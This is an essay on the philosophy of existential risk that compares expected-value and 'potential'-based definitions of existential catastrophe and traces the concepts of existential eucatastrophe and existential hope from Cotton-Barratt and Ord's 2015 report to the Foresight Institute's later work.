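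Cotton-Barratt and Ord pointed out in 2015, however, that the word "potential" in Bostrom's definition needs similar assumptions about probabilities. In a note to *The Precipice*, Ord deliberately leaves to later work the question of how the set of possible futures determines humanity's potential. He suggests that potential could be the value of the best future still open to humanity, or the expected value of the future if humanity followed the best possible policy.

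Carlsmith quotes this note in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* and adds worries of his own, including that a future can be open to someone who will almost certainly never choose it. A totalitarian government could create a wonderful future if it wanted to, in the same sense that Carlsmith could jump out of a window. He therefore loosely defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the paths along which civilisation "could realistically develop", and invites readers to substitute their own definition.

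Carlsmith considers using expected value but sees difficulties besides its dependence on how good the future currently looks. If the probabilities are subjective, learning that the universe is much smaller than people thought could count as an existential catastrophe. We would also have to decide whether to use the probability a person holds now or the one they would hold after, say, six months of thought. Like Ord, he does not try to settle these issues.

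The example of the smaller universe is another version of the bad-news problem, and both of Greaves's preferred approaches deal with it. Suppose people think the universe is equally likely to have room for a future worth 1,000 or one worth only 100, so that expected value is 550. If they learn that it is the smaller one, expected value falls to 100, a loss of 82 per cent. Learning this does not change the size of the universe, so imaging on the arrival of the evidence leaves expected value at 550, and the objective chances do not change either. Six months of thought would not change evidential probability, because it depends on what the evidence supports and not on what someone happens to think today.

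Carlsmith's other difficulty, the need for premises about how good the future looks, is harder to avoid, even for those who do not mention expected value. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, uses Carlsmith's argument as a leading formulation of the case that AI systems could seek power and disempower humanity. The argument's last premise is that such disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Thorstad notes that one could deny this premise by arguing that adding people to the world does not make it better, that our descendants might suffer, or that our replacements might be wiser and more numerous than we are. Anyone who answers these objections has to say how good the future would be with and without humanity in charge.

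### Three readings of "potential"

Greaves examines both of Ord's options, along with the possibility that potential is simply expected value.

If "potential" means the value of the best future that remains possible, a catastrophe is an event that drastically lowers that value. Greaves's first objection is that nothing may ever become strictly impossible. Even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity exactly as it was. Her second objection uses the regime with a 1 per cent chance of escape. The best possible future is still escape followed by flourishing, so potential is the same as before the takeover, although expected value has fallen from 100 to 1.

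The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose there is a one in a billion chance of a future worth 10,000, and otherwise the best available future is worth 100. An event that rules out the better future reduces potential by 99 per cent but reduces expected value by only about 0.00001.

Greaves argues that counting only realistic possibilities, as the word "realistically" in Carlsmith's definition suggests, would still require probabilities, because any distinction between live and merely theoretical possibilities has to depend on how probable they are. A rule that ignored everything below 2 per cent, for example, would make the takeover a catastrophe if the chance of escape was 1 per cent but not if it was 3 per cent. It makes more sense to weight each possibility by its probability, as expected value does.

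Humanity's potential could be defined as the expected value of the future if humanity followed the best policy available to it. Greaves objects that many existential catastrophes are catastrophes because humanity won't follow that policy. In a permanent dictatorship, the best policy for humanity would include the dictators giving up power. Under this definition, humanity's potential therefore appears to be intact, even though the dictators won't give up power.

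Perhaps "humanity" should mean only the people trying to escape. If even their best plan has a 1 per cent chance of success, potential is low, as it should be. But then we have to decide whose good behaviour to assume. Ord makes this harder by saying that "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agents we create. If AI systems that seized power were moral agents, the best policy for humanity would include those systems giving it back.

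Unlike expected value, this reading preserves the distinction Convergence Analysis draws between destroying humanity's potential and keeping it but never using it well. If people remain free to build a future worth 100, but a cultural change makes it 90 per cent likely that they will settle for one worth 10, expected value falls to 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 10 = 19. The change then counts as an existential catastrophe if the cut-off is 50 per cent, even though expected value under the best policy is still 100. It seems natural to say that these people are wasting their potential and have not lost it. It is less clear whether the distinction should matter, since the future is likely to be just as poor either way.

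Greaves thinks the only reading of "potential" that works is expected value itself. A takeover is terrible because it makes much worse futures much more likely, and potential can only reflect this if it takes account of probabilities. She concludes that definitions based on potential, properly understood, are equivalent to definitions based on expected value. She does not object in principle to the word "potential", but thinks it is less confusing to use expected value directly. If she is right, Ord's wording does not avoid the question of which probabilities to use.

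Another idea in the 2015 thread was to count the options available to humanity without saying how valuable they are. The reader who reported it doubted that it could work. An objective count of options may end up as a count of particles and the ways they could be arranged, which is not what anyone cares about.

The same reader thought the expected-value definition was correct but rarely needed. They found "potential" more meaningful in practice and thought it worked with many values. Most later writers have also kept the word. *La Última Frontera de La Filosofía* (2025) uses Bostrom's definition, as do MacAskill and Assadi. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment as separate outcomes and does not rank them on a single severity scale, but it still defines existential risk from AI by outcomes that permanently destroy or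 drastically curtail humanity's "future potential".

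## Existential eucatastrophe and existential hope

Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition (iv) describes an existential eucatastrophe as an event after which there is "much more expected value" than before. In Example B, the regime's takeover was an existential catastrophe. If humanity later escaped after all, expected value would rise from 1 back to 100, so the escape would be an existential eucatastrophe. Existential hope is the chance of an existential eucatastrophe, just as existential risk is the chance of an existential catastrophe.

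Greaves points out that if we call the escape in Example B a eucatastrophe, we can say that the takeover was worth almost any sacrifice to avoid, given the evidence at the time, and also that it turned out far less bad than anyone expected.

J. R. R. Tolkien coined "eucatastrophe" for the sudden turn for the better that often comes at the end of a fairy tale. The Greek prefix *eu-* means "good", and "catastrophe" has its older sense of a turn that resolves the plot of a drama. In *The Lord of the Rings*, the eucatastrophe comes when Gollum attacks Frodo and the Ring is destroyed, just as Sauron seems certain to win. Definition (iv) also involves an improvement, but it doesn't require anyone to be in danger beforehand or to notice the change. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's main historical example happened before anyone existed.

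### The origin of life and the great filter

Cotton-Barratt and Ord's example of an existential eucatastrophe is the origin of life, which may have greatly increased the expected value of the Earth's future. They think the rise of multicellular life and of intelligence may also have been eucatastrophes, to the extent that they were not inevitable. Greaves adds the industrial revolution, and suggests space settlement, human enhancement and "friendly" advanced AI as possible future examples.

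More generally, Cotton-Barratt and Ord say that passing any "great filter", a term the economist Robin Hanson introduced in the 1990s, is an existential eucatastrophe. The universe has an enormous number of planets, but we see no sign of civilisations spreading through space, so at least one step between lifeless matter and such a civilisation must be very unlikely. That step is the filter, and it could be in our past or still ahead of us.

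Suppose a planet has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing the filter, and its future is worth 100 if it passes and 0 if it doesn't. The expected value of its future is 0.1 beforehand and 100 after it passes, so passing multiplies the expected value by a thousand. If the chance had been 90 per cent, passing would have multiplied the expected value by only about 1.1, and if it had been 100 per cent, passing would not have changed the expected value.

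The origin of life was therefore a eucatastrophe only if it could easily have failed to happen. If the chemistry of the early Earth made life almost certain, expected value was already high before the first cell appeared. The same goes for future inventions. When Cotton-Barratt asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum in 2015 what existential hopes people could aim for, one suggested copying human minds onto computers and automating all necessary labour. Another doubted that these would raise long-term expected value much, because humanity would probably develop them eventually.

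Cotton-Barratt and Ord use objective probabilities, which suit the origin of life better than the evidential probabilities Greaves prefers. We already know that life arose, so supposing this does not raise the expected value of the future. For past catastrophes, Greaves uses the evidence people had beforehand, but nobody had any evidence before life began, so we would have to imagine an observer looking at the lifeless Earth.

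It also matters whose future we measure. Cotton-Barratt and Ord refer to the future of the planet. If there were 1,000 planets like the one above, their combined expected value would be 100, and one of them passing the filter would raise it to 199.9. A thousandfold gain for that planet would only roughly double the total.

### How large a gain

"Much more" is as vague as "a large fraction" in definition (iii). Greaves requires a gain at least comparable to the existing expected value of humanity's future. In a footnote that credits Ord, she adds that one could instead require a gain many times as large. She finds it unclear which version would be more useful.

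Under the lower threshold, a eucatastrophe must add about as much expected value as extinction would remove. If humanity's future has an expected value of 50, immediate extinction would remove 50, so a eucatastrophe would have to add roughly 50.

The higher threshold fits better with a strict definition of catastrophe. If a catastrophe has to destroy at least 90 per cent of expected value, the mildest one reduces it from 100 to 10. Undoing that damage adds 90, which is nine times what was left. If a catastrophe only has to destroy 50 per cent, the mildest one reduces expected value from 100 to 50, and undoing it adds only as much as was left. The escape in Example B adds 99 times what was left, so it meets both thresholds.

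An event can't destroy more than 100 per cent of expected value unless it leads to something worse than extinction, but there is no fixed limit on a gain. In practice, though, a civilisation that already has good prospects may have little room to improve. The civilisation in the earlier example has a 20 per cent chance of tyranny and an expected value of 82 out of 100, so making sure that it flourishes would add only 22 per cent. It faces plenty of existential risk but has no existential hope, unless some possible future is worth far more than 100.

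### Whether the concept adds anything

Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that people should seek eucatastrophes as well as avoid catastrophes, but they admit that in some ways this isn't new. They read Bostrom's definition as comparing our future with the best we could achieve, so that failing to achieve a eucatastrophe already counts as a catastrophe.

They answer that people think more naturally about events than about non-events. If life could have arisen on a planet but never did, one could call this an existential catastrophe lasting billions of years, but they find it much clearer to say that a eucatastrophe failed to happen. Greaves similarly points out that founding the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet is an event, while never founding one is not. An event that made settlement much less likely could still be a catastrophe.

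If "potential" means the value of the best future still possible, there can't be any eucatastrophes. Greaves notes that potential in this sense can fall but never rise, because a future that was once impossible can't become possible later.

Greaves uses a simple model to test whether raising existential hope differs from reducing existential risk. It has two possible outcomes, one much better than the other, and both much better than extinction. For example, they could be worth 100 and 10, with extinction worth 0. The table shows how much expected value would change if one outcome became certain.

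| Chance of the good outcome | Expected value now | Gain if the good outcome becomes certain | Loss if the bad outcome becomes certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55 | 82% | 82% |
| 95% | 95.5 | 5% | 90% |
| 5% | 14.5 | 590% | 31% |

When the good outcome has a 50 per cent chance, it is roughly a eucatastrophe and the bad outcome is a catastrophe, at least with a 50 per cent cut-off. Making the good outcome more likely then both reduces existential risk and raises existential hope. At 95 per cent, the good outcome is close to the status quo, so there is a risk but no comparable hope. At 5 per cent, there is hope but no comparable risk, because people already expect the bad outcome and have little left to lose.

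If we require a eucatastrophe to at least double expected value and a catastrophe to at least halve it, the two labels apply together only when the chance of the good outcome is between about 11 and 44 per cent. But the labels don't affect the value of an action. Raising the chance of the good outcome by one percentage point adds 0.9 to expected value in every row.

With a third possible outcome, the difference between the two aims can matter more, because they can favour different projects. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of extinction, a 70 per cent chance of a mediocre future worth 10, and a 10 per cent chance of a great one worth 100. Expected value is 17. One project halves the risk of extinction by moving ten percentage points to the mediocre future, which raises expected value to 18. Another moves ten percentage points from the mediocre future to the great one, which raises expected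 value to 26. Only the second project raises existential hope. It doesn't reduce existential risk if an existential catastrophe must lose at least 50 per cent of expected value, because ending up with the mediocre future would lose only 41 per cent.

These figures favour the second project because I made the great future ten times as good as the mediocre one. But some efforts do aim to improve the future without preventing extinction. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi suggest treaties that lapse unless governments renew them, and a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, so that nobody locks in a poor arrangement too early. Some of the gains may be far too small to be eucatastrophes.

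A single decision can also raise both risk and hope. A LessWrong reader imagined a passing alien craft that humanity could call back only within the next ten years. The aliens might destroy the Earth or raise humanity to their own level of civilisation. Someone who considered only existential risk would not call them back, but judging by expected value would require weighing both possibilities.

### Aiming for a well-prepared world

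Cotton-Barratt and Ord believe people are already pursuing both strategies. Some try to identify and prevent particular threats, which reduces existential risk. Others try to steer towards a world that is "robustly well-prepared" for whatever comes, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord describe as seeking to increase existential hope.

Greaves finds the connection unclear. We could prepare for dangers or for opportunities, and preparing for further dangers is just an indirect and general way of reducing existential risk.

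Cotton-Barratt's examples partly support her. On the Effective Altruism Forum, he suggested governance with a longer-term focus, and said that the benefit might come from lower existential risk afterwards. But definition (iv) allows for this, because it covers a large rise in expected value whatever the cause. Suppose humanity has a 90 per cent chance of surviving the coming dangers with better institutions and a 20 per cent chance without them. Survival is worth 100, and the chance of getting the institutions is 10 per cent. Expected value is 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 20 = 27. Getting the institutions would more than triple it, to 90, while failing to get them would lower it only to 20.

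Creating the institutions is therefore a eucatastrophe, even though all of their value comes from reducing risk. Greaves is right that preparation has no special connection with hope. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's distinction does capture the difference between aiming to stop a particular threat and aiming to reach a state from which humanity can deal with many threats.

Another LessWrong reader worried about encouraging people to seek eucatastrophes. The reader thought the main chance to influence the long-term future would come with the creation of AI, when people ought to cooperate and accept a good enough outcome. If everyone tried to create a "personal" eucatastrophe, they might quarrel over whose ideal future to build, whereas people who disagree about what is best can often agree that they don't want to die.

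Cotton-Barratt tended to agree that what mattered most was whether there would be a long future at all. But he replied that focusing on risks might draw too much attention to strategies that tackle them directly, when it would be better to aim for "a positive intermediate state". This partly answers the worry, because people with different ideals may all want a peaceful and well-governed world in which to work out what to do next, though they could still compete over who governs it.

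### The name

Cotton-Barratt and Ord had trouble naming their concept because, as Cotton-Barratt remarked in 2015, English has no word for the chance of something good. Early drafts used only "existential eucatastrophe". Someone warned them that "eucatastrophe" was obscure and that most people would see "catastrophe" in it and assume it meant something bad.

A forum reader objected that "existential hope" sounded like the opposite of existential despair, and preferred the terms "astronomical risks" and "astronomical benefits". Cotton-Barratt had not thought of this but did not think it ruled out the term. The confusion is understandable, since some philosophers use "existential hope" for a kind of hope that helps people find meaning in their lives, an idea they trace to Gabriel Marcel and Josef Pieper.

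Readers proposed "existential dream", "reward", "opportunity", "profit" and "gain". "Dream" has pleasant associations but doesn't sound like something that can increase or decrease, as a risk can. The person who suggested "profit" and "gain" thought they sounded mercantile.

The search resumed in early 2022, when the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, offered 0.15 ether, then worth about $500, for a better word than "eucatastrophe". The institute's *Re-launching Existentialhope.com* explains that many people hear the word as an odd pronunciation of "catastrophe". Suggestions included "windfall", "bonanza" and "anastrophe", Greek for an upward turn. "Anastrophe" already has a meaning in linguistics, and several people thought any word ending in "-strophe" would suggest disaster. The winner was "efflorescence", or flowering, but it has not replaced Tolkien's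 word.

### Later uses of "existential hope"

The Foresight Institute has done the most to spread the term "existential hope". Its president, Allison Duettmann, started the website ExistentialHope.com, which Moore (2018) says was named after Cotton-Barratt and Ord's report. The site was meant to make good futures more likely by getting people to imagine them clearly, which would counter pessimism and paralysis.

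In Cotton-Barratt and Ord's 2015 report, hope is a probability, whereas Anders Sandberg calls it a mental state in *A bit of existential hope for Christmas (and beyond)*. Following the philosopher Jayne Waterworth, he says that someone who hopes must desire an uncertain outcome and look forward to it in some way. He separates hope from optimism, since a person can expect most things to go badly and still hope. He argues that people have realistic grounds for hoping for eucatastrophes because humanity has greatly improved its prospects before.

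But people's hope can fail to match the probability of a eucatastrophe. Under the regime in Example B, there is a 1 per cent chance of a eucatastrophe even if everyone has given up. If the regime secretly closes the escape route, people may go on hoping when there is no chance left.

The Foresight Institute's 2022 newsletter quotes definition (iv) but also explains "eucatastrophe" as "good surprise". Christine Peterson, the institute's co-founder, suggested that reviving a dog after cryopreservation (storage at very low temperatures) would inspire existential hope. The revival would be a surprise, but it is doubtful that it would meet definition (iv). Much of its importance would be as evidence that revival is possible, and good news does not raise objective probabilities. To meet the definition, the event would have to make a much better future more likely, for instance by attracting money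 and talent that longevity research would not otherwise have received.

The Foresight Institute's *Existential Hope* programme has since moved further from the 2015 meaning. Its newsletter introduction, *What if the future could actually be good?*, defines existential hope as the belief that people can build a future in which humanity flourishes. This definition doesn't mention expected value or how large an improvement has to be. The programme runs a podcast and supports seven early-career fellows a year. *Launching the $10,000 Existential Hope Meme Prize* announced an award for the best meme showing a positive and scientifically grounded future, because most familiar images of the future, such as *1984* and *Black Mirror*, are bleak. In the introduction to *Six Gutenberg Revolutions in a Row*, an interview by Liu, Palmer and Erkers (2026), the programme's director, Beatrice Erkers, describes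 its work as circulating more constructive visions of the future. Such visions could raise existential hope in the original sense if they led people to bring about a eucatastrophe, but that is a further claim about how people behave.

David Manheim, a researcher on long-term risks, stayed closer to the report in a talk for the Foresight Institute. The institute's *Eucatastrophes & Dynamic Stability* quotes definition (iv) in its summary of the talk and includes a warning against both catastrophe and locking in a wasteful status quo. This warning is close to Cotton-Barratt and Ord's point that a missed eucatastrophe can be as great a loss as a catastrophe.

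SJ Beard, a researcher at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, uses the term differently. In an announcement of one of Beard's talks, CSER describes existential hope as the possibility that humanity can shape its own future to avoid annihilation, which is mostly the hope of escaping existential risk. Beard's book *Existential Hope* (2025) is for people who struggle to find meaning in the face of these threats, so it also comes close to the existentialist sense that worried the forum reader.

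Beard is also wary of aiming for a perfect end state. According to the Foresight Institute's *Can You Build a Great Future by Just Being a Good Person?*, Beard thinks that improving the world one generation at a time is less likely to backfire. Definition (iv) fits such gradual progress badly because it applies to single events. If each of ten generations raised expected value by 30 per cent, the total would be almost fourteen times the starting value, though no generation would have come close to doubling it.

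Chapman (2026), in *Meaning after an AI eucatastrophe*, still uses "eucatastrophe" in its sense from fiction, a sudden turn of events that averts doom. He asks what people would find meaningful if superintelligent AI solved all their problems. He does not measure the change in expected value, and he thinks hope distracts people from the world they actually live in.
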